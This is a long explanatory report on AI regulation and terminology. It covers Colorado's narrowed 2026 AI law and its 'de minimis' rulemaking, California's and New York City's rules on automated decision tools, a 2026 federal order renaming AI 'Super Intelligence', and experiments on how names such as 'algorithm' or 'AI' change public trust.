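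New rules require courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer, according to each one's share of responsibility, when a rejected applicant sues for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the program in a way the developer had intended, marketed or contracted for, and only if the output materially influenced the decision. A vendor that sells a program for scheduling interviews therefore has a defence if an employer uses it to reject applicants.

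The 2026 law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, but it still bars developers and deployers from using a contract to avoid liability for their own discrimination. If a court finds a vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%, for example, a clause requiring the employer to pay the vendor's share as well is void.

### How much of the change came from the new term

The term "automated decision-making technology" accounts for very little of the narrowing. The law would have removed the same duties from companies if legislators had kept "artificial intelligence system" and made every other change. Changing only the definition of the technology would have extended the law to more programs, and lenders with simple scorecards might have had to carry out impact assessments.

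Pressure to weaken the law began when Governor Jared Polis signed it, with reservations, in May 2024. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI Signed*, he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. He also set up a working group. BSA sent its proposed edits that December. The working group eventually proposed both "ADMT" and "materially influence", and FPF, a privacy think tank, confirms that the 2026 law includes several of the group's recommendations.

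In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law, and the federal government moved to join the case. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, and Polis signed the replacement seventeen days later. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think the new law was probably a response to these events. The timing supports this view, but industry had been asking for many of the same changes for two years, so the lawsuit may mainly have sped up the legislature.

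The new name may have had a political purpose. Levi and Ghaemmaghami write that the law leaves AI out of its definition "to avoid being labeled an AI law", though they quote no legislator who said so. If that was the aim, it didn't work very well. The legal news service Law360 used the old label in its headline *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, and the attorney general's office takes questions about the rules at an email address that begins with "ai".

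The new name also did not end the lawsuit against Colorado. The court's order, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, stops the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law "or any legislation replacing or amending" it that passed in the same session. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and the case was continuing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so it could take effect in January without anyone being able to enforce it.

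Removing the duties on discrimination may help Colorado more in court than removing the word "AI". Trump's stated objection to such laws was that they push developers to take race and sex into account, and that objection would also apply to the same duty under another name.

### The fight over "de minimis"

The legislature left it to the attorney general to clarify what "materially influence" means. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law offered two definitions of a de minimis factor in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) and asked the public to choose between them.

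Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. It doesn't become de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

Standard 2 reuses "substantial factor", the central phrase of the repealed law, but without the 2024 definition that made it easy to satisfy. The phrase now has something closer to its everyday meaning, so fewer programs will meet it.

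An employer might choose whom to interview by giving a program's score 20% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the résumé 40% and a work test 40%. An applicant gets 30 from the program, 70 from the recruiter and 75 on the test. Her total is

$$0.2 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 70 + 0.4 \times 75 = 64$$

If the employer interviews everyone with 66 or more, she does not get an interview. With 45 from the program, she would have had 67 and got one. Under Standard 1, the score is clearly more than trivial. Under Standard 2, the employer could call it de minimis because the recruiter and the test together counted four times as much. That is hard to accept, since the score changed the result.

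The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) predicted that the choice of standard would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Business groups wanted Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department to strengthen that standard and to state that a program does not materially influence a decision when it sorts people out for human review. The department adopted Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October.

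The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed this but objected that the draft still presumes an output influences a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the program triggers the presumption, and a more accurate program triggers it more often.

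The Chamber has a point, because agreement between a program and a recruiter on a rejection is weak evidence that the program caused it. Suppose each independently picks 10 of 87 applicants. Of the 77 people the recruiter rejects, the program will on average also have rejected about 68, because both reject most applicants.

But an employer can rebut the presumption, and is much better placed to do so than anyone else because it knows who looked at the score and when. Under the August draft of Standard 1, for instance, it could show that the recruiter recorded a judgment before seeing the output. An applicant has no access to such records. If the attorney general had to prove influence without a presumption, employers would benefit from not keeping them. A mistaken presumption also places only a modest burden on the employer, mainly an explanation to the applicant and perhaps a human review.

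EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, commented on the definition of "materially influence" in July, together with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC regards the draft as a step forward, but at the public hearing on 26 October its lawyer, Kara Williams, called for stronger rules and testified that many of the draft's provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. This is a serious concern with Standard 2 because an employer largely controls how much weight a score officially has. It could list several other criteria, describe them as more important and conclude that it owes applicants nothing.

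The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules. Crenshaw says the office has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around.

### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) mostly by changing a verb. The agency's 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, meaning its output was a key factor in a person's decision. In 2025 the agency removed that phrase, along with its references to artificial intelligence. The final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

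Removing "artificial intelligence" made little difference to which decisions the rules covered, because the draft's definition of ADMT was already based on computation and mentioned AI only as an example. Removing "facilitate" narrowed the rules much more. If a recruiter relied heavily on a program's score but made the final choice, the draft would have covered the program, but the final rules may well not.

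"Substantially replace" also has a stricter meaning than the words suggest. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business must use the output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". A program that does 90% of the work does not meet this test if a person is properly involved in the rest. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so an employee who approves whatever the program recommends does not count.

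Businesses used California's rules as an argument in Colorado. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's "non-de minimis factor" was a much lower threshold than California's "replace or substantially replace", and asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the law where a human keeps full authority. Standard 2 partly meets that request. The test is whether the decision-maker understood the subject, analysed independent information and had the authority to decide, which is close to California's test of human involvement. Colorado's rules could therefore move closer to California's even though its statute still refers to technology that only guides or assists a decision.

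### New York City: what counts as "substantially assist"

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. It applies to employers that use scores, classifications or recommendations from a computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

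The city's 2023 rules define "substantially assist" more narrowly than the word "assist" suggests. A program meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives a score slightly less weight than an interview therefore does not need an audit.

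Few employers have published an audit report. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer has nothing to publish if it doesn't use such a program or decides that its program falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

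Weak enforcement is also part of the explanation. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases. Both used the same definition, so the difference must come from how closely each looked. No one knows how many more audits employers would publish if the definition used a broader verb.

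### One résumé-ranking program under three sets of rules

Suppose an employer with offices in Denver, Los Angeles and New York uses the same program everywhere to score 87 applicants, of whom it will interview 10. The program learned from past hiring data and processes personal data, so it fits all three definitions of the technology. Whether the rules apply depends on what the recruiter does with the scores:

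| Use of the score | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 | California | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program rejects 77 applicants and nobody reads their files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recruiter approves the ranking without authority to change it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A trained recruiter reads every file, but the score has the most weight | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
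| The score has 20% of the weight, and two other criteria have 40% each | Probably | Probably not | No | No |

All the rules give the same result when the program in effect decides alone. They give different results when a competent person takes part, which is how many employers would describe their own hiring. Replacing "ADMT" with "AI" would not change any of the answers in the table for this program. The change could matter for a program that awards points by rules a manager wrote. Colorado's and California's definitions can cover such a program, but New York's probably does not.

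The employer's size also matters. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing it. Colorado's rules have no such minimums and include nonprofits.

Even where the rules all apply, they give a rejected applicant different rights. In Denver, the employer must explain the program's role within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for corrections and a human review. In Los Angeles, she can find out how the program used her information and normally either opt out or appeal to a person. The employer need not offer either option if it uses the program solely to assess ability to do the job and the program does not unlawfully discriminate.

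In New York she can read the audit summary, which compares outcomes across groups. If the program selects 12% of men and 9% of women, for example, the women's impact ratio is $9/12 = 0.75$. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit doesn't show why the program ranked her where it did. She may be able to sue the program's vendor as the employer's "agent", as the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* is trying to do, but that depends on discrimination law, not on any of these definitions.

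## The 2026 US order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the federal executive branch. It instructs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" (AI) with "Super Intelligence" (SI) but keeps the existing legal definition. The order changed little except the name, whereas Colorado's legislators changed a name, a trigger and a list of duties at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect the new name had there.

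Trump had announced the idea a week earlier, Axios reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026). He told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What the order covers and what it leaves alone

Agencies must use the new term in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks how the government carries out the order, also quotes an instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, that might let an agency ignore a letter that mentions AI, unless a statute requires a reply.

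The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that statutes and existing regulations, contracts, grants and other agency documents keep the old term. The order also sets no date for the switch. As Inside the Suits points out, an agency page that still has "AI" on it therefore does not violate the order.

The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever counts as "artificial intelligence" under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. The official text on GovInfo defines artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined ...". Congress took this wording from the OECD's 2019 definition.

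That sentence doesn't require a system to be especially capable. A bank's logistic regression credit scorecard predicts who will default, for an objective that people chose, so the federal government should now call it Super Intelligence in press releases. The same goes for a program that ranks job applicants.

Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy used the same definition under the old name, giving "artificial intelligence" "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" (Federal Register, 2025). Both names therefore refer to the same systems, and the new one did not change any company's duties. Wiley accordingly concludes that the 2026 order changes federal terminology but that the scope of federal law stays the same until Congress amends the statutes.

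### The reasons for the new name

Trump's main argument is that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer fits the technology. The computer scientist John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order argues that the most advanced systems now go well beyond copying or automating separate parts of human thought. In early December Trump called the new name "a much more accurate term", though he added that "sometimes it might be too super".

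The order may also have had a political motive. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing is consistent with such a motive but is only weak evidence of it.

The stated argument concerns frontier systems, but the definition covers almost everything that anyone has called AI. Even if the word "super" fits the strongest models of 2026, it doesn't fit the bank's scorecard. A definition limited to frontier systems would have suited the argument better, but agencies would still have needed the term "AI" for everything else.

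### "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence"

The most common objection is that the term already had another meaning. Six days before Trump signed the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that "superintelligence" already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, gave Newsweek a typical definition: "intelligence that surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term "more aspirational than accurate", but Zidkia thinks it reflects where the industry is heading.

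The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. That difference disappears in speech and is already disappearing in print. Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Newsweek's article on the order, spells it as one word in the headline.

The overlap matters because people use the older term, "superintelligence", in warnings. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The Department of Energy has announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Someone who reads both could easily conclude that the government is funding the technology Wang warned about.

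A bill in Congress adds a third meaning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on it six days before the order. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". Developing such a system could bring up to 20 years in prison.

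The bill's first test is easier to meet than Zidkia's, because a system only has to match humans and the summary doesn't specify the best ones. The three meanings give different results for the same systems:

| System | Trump's order | Zidkia's definition | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecard fitted by logistic regression | Yes | No | No |
| Model that matches an average person at most mental tasks | Yes | No | Probably |
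| Model that beats the best experts in virtually every field | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who has adopted the name

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an executive order telling state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella writes that it directly contradicts Trump's order. The wording does, but the two orders do not conflict legally, because Trump's applies to the federal executive branch and Newsom's to state agencies.

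Trump's order doesn't bind Congress either. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, posted in early December that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they meet or nearly meet "the high bar of super intelligence", so he still uses the older meaning of the term. Lieu called this a guarantee, but he doesn't control what other members write.

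On 8 October, Trump called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", while the White House itself was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). Later that month he asked when The Wall Street Journal would switch to "Super Intelligence", and promised to officially ban the old term from "all relevant documents, and everything else".

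The government's main websites changed within about a month. On 2 October, Inside the Suits found "Lead the World in AI" in the menu of the White House home page and counted 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov, with no mention of Super Intelligence on either page. By 29 October, the menu had "Lead the World in SI", and AI.gov was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". One "AI.Gov" link remained in the White House menu.

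Other agencies still mix the terms. Giella found that officials were mostly complying in early December, but the State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, calls it a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. In the Department of Energy's announcement, six of the 12 Office of Science projects have "AI" in their names. Renaming one of them, "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS), would also require a new acronym.

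None of this mixing seems to have had legal consequences, and some of it is to be expected, since the order has no deadline. Private companies are free to ignore the order, but some executives have adopted the term. Michael Dell, head of the computer maker Dell, announced "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after Trump signed the order, and Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)" two days later.

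### Two vocabularies in contracts and compliance

Federal documents now use one name for AI, while statutes, state laws and most private contracts use another. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, written for an association of privacy professionals, argues that organisations need to manage two vocabularies rather than decide whether to replace every reference to AI. The two vocabularies may refer to the same systems in some settings and to different ones in others.

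Suppose a vendor sells its résumé-ranking program to a federal agency under a 2025 contract that requires it to report any use of "artificial intelligence". The order does not change that contract. In 2027 the agency invites new bids and asks each bidder whether its product uses "Super Intelligence". The vendor's sales team has only seen the term in articles about machines that outsmart humanity, so it answers no, although the correct answer under the order's definition is yes.

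If the invitation repeats the definition in section 9401(3), the mistake is plainly the vendor's. If it doesn't, the vendor can argue that the definition applies only for the purposes of the order, and that the term doesn't ordinarily cover a program that sorts résumés. The agency would probably win, because the order is public and explains why the agency chose the word. But repeating the definition in the invitation would have saved both sides the legal fees.

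A vendor that copies the federal term into its brochures takes a different risk. A private employer may read "Super Intelligence" as a claim about the program's quality and complain if the program ranks applicants no better than competing products do.

Compliance staff could miss new government guidance, because many companies have internal policies on "AI" and search for guidance using that term. The administration's Super Intelligence Task Force has already announced guidance on AI compliance, and a search for "artificial intelligence" may not find such guidance if it follows the order strictly. The White House has also made older documents harder to trace. As Inside the Suits noticed, its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order retroactively gave a policy from March 2026, six months before the order, the name "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework".

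Wiley is more concerned about federal terms diverging from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own rules. How far they diverge depends largely on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops voluntary AI standards and risk-management frameworks. NIST has announced that it is updating its communications to include the new term. Companies that refer to its frameworks by name may have to list both the old and new names for a while.

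These costs are probably small. A company that operates in Europe and Colorado already has to track an "AI system" under one law and "automated decision-making technology" under another, and those terms differ in substance. As long as SI means the same thing as AI in section 9401(3), the company only has to track one more name for an existing definition.

### What would change if Congress defined the term

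Trump's order also starts a process that could change the law. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. The proposal also had to address changes to the statutory definition of AI and any further action the president should take.

It is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline or what he proposed. The order requires him to submit the text to the president, so a draft could exist that nobody outside the White House has seen. Wiley expects the text to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He stressed economic growth and scientific discovery, and opposed new international bodies that might hold back innovation. The speech suggests what the administration wants from AI policy but offers little indication of how it would word a definition.

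Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in a statute might narrow the law even if Congress kept the old definition, although the same change has no legal effect in an executive order. Ordinary speakers would not call a credit scorecard superintelligent. Even if the definition covered one, a judge who followed *Bond v. United States*, the chemical weapons case, would have a better reason to exclude it from a law on "Super Intelligence" than from a law on "artificial intelligence".

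Congress could also replace the definition of AI with one that covers only frontier systems, which would have much larger effects than a change of name alone. Wiley lists laws that a new definition might affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the provisions that authorise NIST's standards work and federal research programmes. If those laws covered only frontier systems, it would be doubtful whether NIST's mandate still extended to ordinary hiring software. State laws with their own definitions, like Colorado's, would stay the same unless Congress overrode them.

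Keeping "artificial intelligence" in the statutes and adding a narrower "Super Intelligence" beside it would cause the most confusion. Lieu's usage points in this direction, and it is a sensible way to write laws. But Trump's order would still require agencies to say "SI" for everything that section 9401(3) covers. A company reading that "SI developers" must do something would have to work out whether the agency meant the few frontier developers covered by the statute or every maker of predictive software. Trump could fix this by amending the order.

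### The effect on public opinion

Trump invited his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence" as the new name for AI, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The voters were followers who chose to take part, and they could not vote for "artificial intelligence". So the poll doesn't show that even Trump's supporters prefer the new name to the old one, or that the new name changes how anyone feels about the technology.

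No published poll or experiment seems to have compared public reactions to "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence". "Super" is a word of praise, and the new name may reassure people who dislike "artificial". But people who have heard warnings about superintelligence may find it more alarming than "AI".

An experiment comparing the two terms would be hard to interpret, because many participants would recognise "Super Intelligence" as Trump's term and their ratings could reflect their opinion of him. Experiments on labels without that association, such as "algorithm" and "computer program", are therefore a poor guide to how Americans will react to "Super Intelligence".

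## Experiments on the words "AI", "algorithm" and "computer program"

"Artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program" are easier to compare than "Super Intelligence" because people used all three for the same systems long before any politician took sides over the terms. Langer and colleagues ran two online studies of such names and released the results in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so most of their participants had probably never used a capable chatbot.

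### How ten names changed people's picture of a system

In the first study, 397 people each rated a system under one of ten names, among them "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "decision support system". Langer and colleagues then worked out how much of the variance in each rating the name explained. The usual measure of this share is

$$\eta^2=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

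Here $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the overall average. $SS_{\text{between}}$ is what that sum would be if each person had given their group's average rating. The share is 0 if all ten groups have the same average, and it approaches 1 if the groups differ but people who saw the same name nearly agree.

| Rating | Variance explained by the name |
|---|---|
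| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Anthropomorphism | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

These effects are large for a change of a word or two. Even at 11%, the ten group averages are spread about a third as widely as the ratings of people who all saw the same name. At 44%, they are spread nearly nine tenths as widely.

The effects on familiarity and tangibility are the least surprising. More people know the word "computer" than "decision support system", and a computer is a physical object, so these ratings may only show that participants understood the words. The effects on perceived competence and controllability matter more for law and policy, because people who think a system is hard to control have a reason to want rules for it.

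The name did not affect how participants compared the system's ability with that of humans. People can evidently think quite differently about "artificial intelligence" and "a computer program" without expecting either one to compare better with humans.

### Lee's experiment and the attempt to repeat it

For their second study, Langer and colleagues returned to an older experiment. Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, had asked 228 Americans in September 2016 to read about a decision at work. Some read that an algorithm had made it, and others that a human manager had. Each participant saw one of four decisions: telling a factory worker which machine part to check, calling a barista in at short notice, choosing job applicants for interviews, or evaluating a call-centre employee from the content and tone of his calls. They then rated the decision on scales from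 1 to 7:

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory task | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Café shift | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Hiring | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Call-centre evaluation | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The gaps are statistically significant for hiring and evaluation but not for the factory and the café. Lee concluded that people trust algorithms as much as they trust managers with "mechanical" tasks, but less with tasks that seem to need human skills. Lee had expected people to find algorithms fairer than managers at the human tasks, since a manager can play favourites, but participants found the algorithms much less fair. One participant worried that an applicant "could have a great resume but not hit the key phrases".

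Langer and colleagues repeated the factory and call-centre scenarios with 622 people, attributing the decision either to a human manager or to a system with one of six names. Participants judged an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" to be fairer than "artificial intelligence" in the call centre, but not in the factory. One possible reason is that fairness ratings in the factory were already high and could not rise much. Lee's participants had given the algorithm 5.90 out of 7 for fairness there, compared with 3.39 in the call centre.

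The name also affected trust, but not ratings of procedural justice (the fairness of the process behind a decision). It's odd that the name affected one measure of fairness but not another closely related one, which is a reason to be careful with the fairness result.

The results for trust matter most for other researchers. When Langer and colleagues used Lee's own word, "algorithm", people trusted the system less than the manager even with the factory task, where Lee had found no significant gap. Some of the other names produced no clear gap. A team that tested only one name could therefore have reported either that Lee's finding replicated or that it failed to, depending on the name.

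The word "algorithm" may not have caused the failure, because the studies differed in other ways. Lee's participants read a definition of an algorithm as a set of rules that a computer follows, which Langer and colleagues left out. Langer and colleagues' participants were also mostly British rather than American, and answered several years later. Lee's original result was also not very precise. In the factory scenario, trust in the algorithm was 0.19 points higher than trust in the manager, but the standard errors that Lee reports give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, which is also consistent with modestly higher trust in the manager.

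Comparisons between names within the second study are more reliable, because only the name differed. But a gap may be statistically significant for one name and not for another even when it is almost the same size for both. Dividing 622 people among seven decision-makers leaves about 89 for each, and fewer for any single task. Six names also form 15 possible pairs. The general finding that names affect trust is therefore safer than any claim about a particular pair.

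Langer and colleagues measured fairness and trust with single questions, which are noisier than scales that combine several. They also recruited people online and told them little about the system apart from its name, which probably exaggerates the name's effect. They did not measure perceived risk or support for regulation, so legislators can't tell from their results whether voters would fear "AI" more than "software".

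### Trust after a mistake

In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), participants could judge a system by its performance as well as its name. They made forecasts over 12 rounds with the help of the system, which was nearly perfect except in round six, when it was off by about 20%. Half the participants believed they were using an "AI" system and half an "algorithmic" one, but the errors were the same for both groups. After each round, participants rated their confidence in the system from 0% to 100%.

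Trust after the error was higher for "AI" in all three experiments, although the gap varied a lot:

| Task | Participants in the experiment | "AI" | "Algorithmic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' grades | 286 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Stock prices | 657, shared with the cryptocurrency task | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 657, shared with the stock task | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| Stock prices, third experiment | 561 | 64.7 | 60.2 |

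Candrian and Scherer attribute the gap to whether people expect the error to recur. In the grades experiment, participants thought that an algorithmic system was more likely to make a similar error again, presumably because they believed a system with fixed rules can't learn from a mistake. Telling participants why the error had occurred helped trust in the "algorithmic" system recover faster and removed the gap in satisfaction, but it did not remove the gap in trust immediately after the error.

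They also argue that the gap disappears when the task is hard, because people then blame the task. The gap was significant for stocks but not for cryptocurrencies, which is weaker evidence than it looks. A direct test of whether the two gaps differed was not significant for trust ($p = 0.122$) and only just significant for satisfaction ($p = 0.044$).

The more serious problem is that each name came with a description. Participants read that the "AI" system was self-learning or that the "algorithmic" one followed rules, and they plainly noticed. In the grades experiment, they rated whether the system learned and adapted on a seven-point scale, and the average was 6.49 for the "AI" version and 3.03 for the other. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge that people may have responded to the description and not to the word, which seems likely because their own explanation of the results is about learning.

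*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) supports this reading. In five studies with financial incentives, 1,167 people could use an algorithm for a financial or medical task. They used it more when it had a "learning" label, although the noun stayed the same. If the label is true, relying more on a system that improves over time can be sensible.

A vendor that calls a fixed scoring table "AI" to keep customers' trust after a mistake would exploit a false belief. Candrian and Scherer warn against this practice, known as AI washing, and recommend explaining the error instead.

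### Names that describe different things

People also follow advice more readily under some names than others. In Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, participants predicted stock prices or romantic attraction and received advice. The first study asked 115 people which source they preferred. The second randomly assigned 568 people to different names and measured how far they moved towards the advice:

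$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and gave its advice more weight, whether they were predicting stock prices or attraction. Weight of advice is the distance a person moves from their first guess towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. For example, somebody who first guesses that a share will cost $100, sees advice of $120 and settles on $110 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

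This is better evidence than a trust rating, because participants changed their answers. But "algorithm" and "chatbot" aren't two names for one thing the way "AI" and "SI" are under Trump's order. A chatbot is a program that holds conversations, and few people would choose one to forecast share prices if they could have a program built for that purpose. Participants may have been making a sensible guess about what kind of system they were using. That guess would be wrong if a company added a chat window to a specialised forecasting program and called the product a chatbot.

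The adjective used to describe AI can apparently change people's general impression of it without changing how they judge a particular case, which is usually what a court has to decide. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The label made no significant difference to how participants judged three specific scenarios, but those who had read "trustworthy" thought the technology was easier to use and more benevolent.

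These results don't support a single ranking of names from most to least trusted. "Algorithm" did better than "artificial intelligence" for fairness in the call centre, worse than "AI" after a forecasting error, and better than "chatbot" as a source of advice. Candrian and Scherer suspect that names explain some contradictions in older research. They cite two studies of automated hiring, one in which people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" and one in which they preferred "AI" to a human. The names may well have contributed to this difference, but studies by different teams also differ in many other ways.

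### Perceived risk and support for regulation

The most relevant later experiment on risk varied the language used around the name but not the name itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans between January and May 2026 and kept 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Each article had two versions. For example, one version of a passage about language models stated that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

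The human-like wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has the kind of effect the researchers specified. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including views on loss of human control, safety testing and AI's impact on society. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

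A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a change. Hou and colleagues therefore gave another group articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers came to see AI's impact on society as less positive (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). The safety testing result is less certain because the questions before and after the articles were different and always came in the same order. This doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, because both groups answered the same questions.

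Even the articles about catastrophe did not clearly change views on loss of control. The finding that human-like wording had no effect on those views is therefore weaker evidence than the finding for society as a whole, where the survey did detect a change.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, found no overall effect of human-like wording on trust. They invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and a shopping assistant, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each. Their 954 participants chose between two products of the same kind, one described in each style. Wording did make a difference for particular products. In the first study, for instance, participants chose the recommendation system with the human-like description 185 times out of 323 (57%). But the kind of product, combined with the kind of human-like language, seemed to matter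 more than human-like language in general.

Both experiments made clear to participants what sort of technology they were reading about, so neither shows what would happen if researchers replaced "AI" with "computer program". But the results are evidence against the idea that people hold their views of AI so loosely that any change of vocabulary will shift them. Seven pages of articles also contain far more information than the short scenarios Langer and colleagues used, which may be why the wording mattered so little.

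Surveys on regulation have not settled whether the name "AI" affects people's answers. Lima (2026) asked 1,421 people about 48 AI systems and found that they considered all of them moderately risky and wanted all of them regulated, but not banned. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, leaves most AI systems without requirements. People may want minimum standards for any software that affects them, or they may be reacting to the word "AI" more than to how each system is used. Describing the same 48 systems to a second group as "computer programs" would show which explanation is better. If support for regulation fell sharply, lawmakers should be wary of treating the original answers as opinions about the systems themselves.

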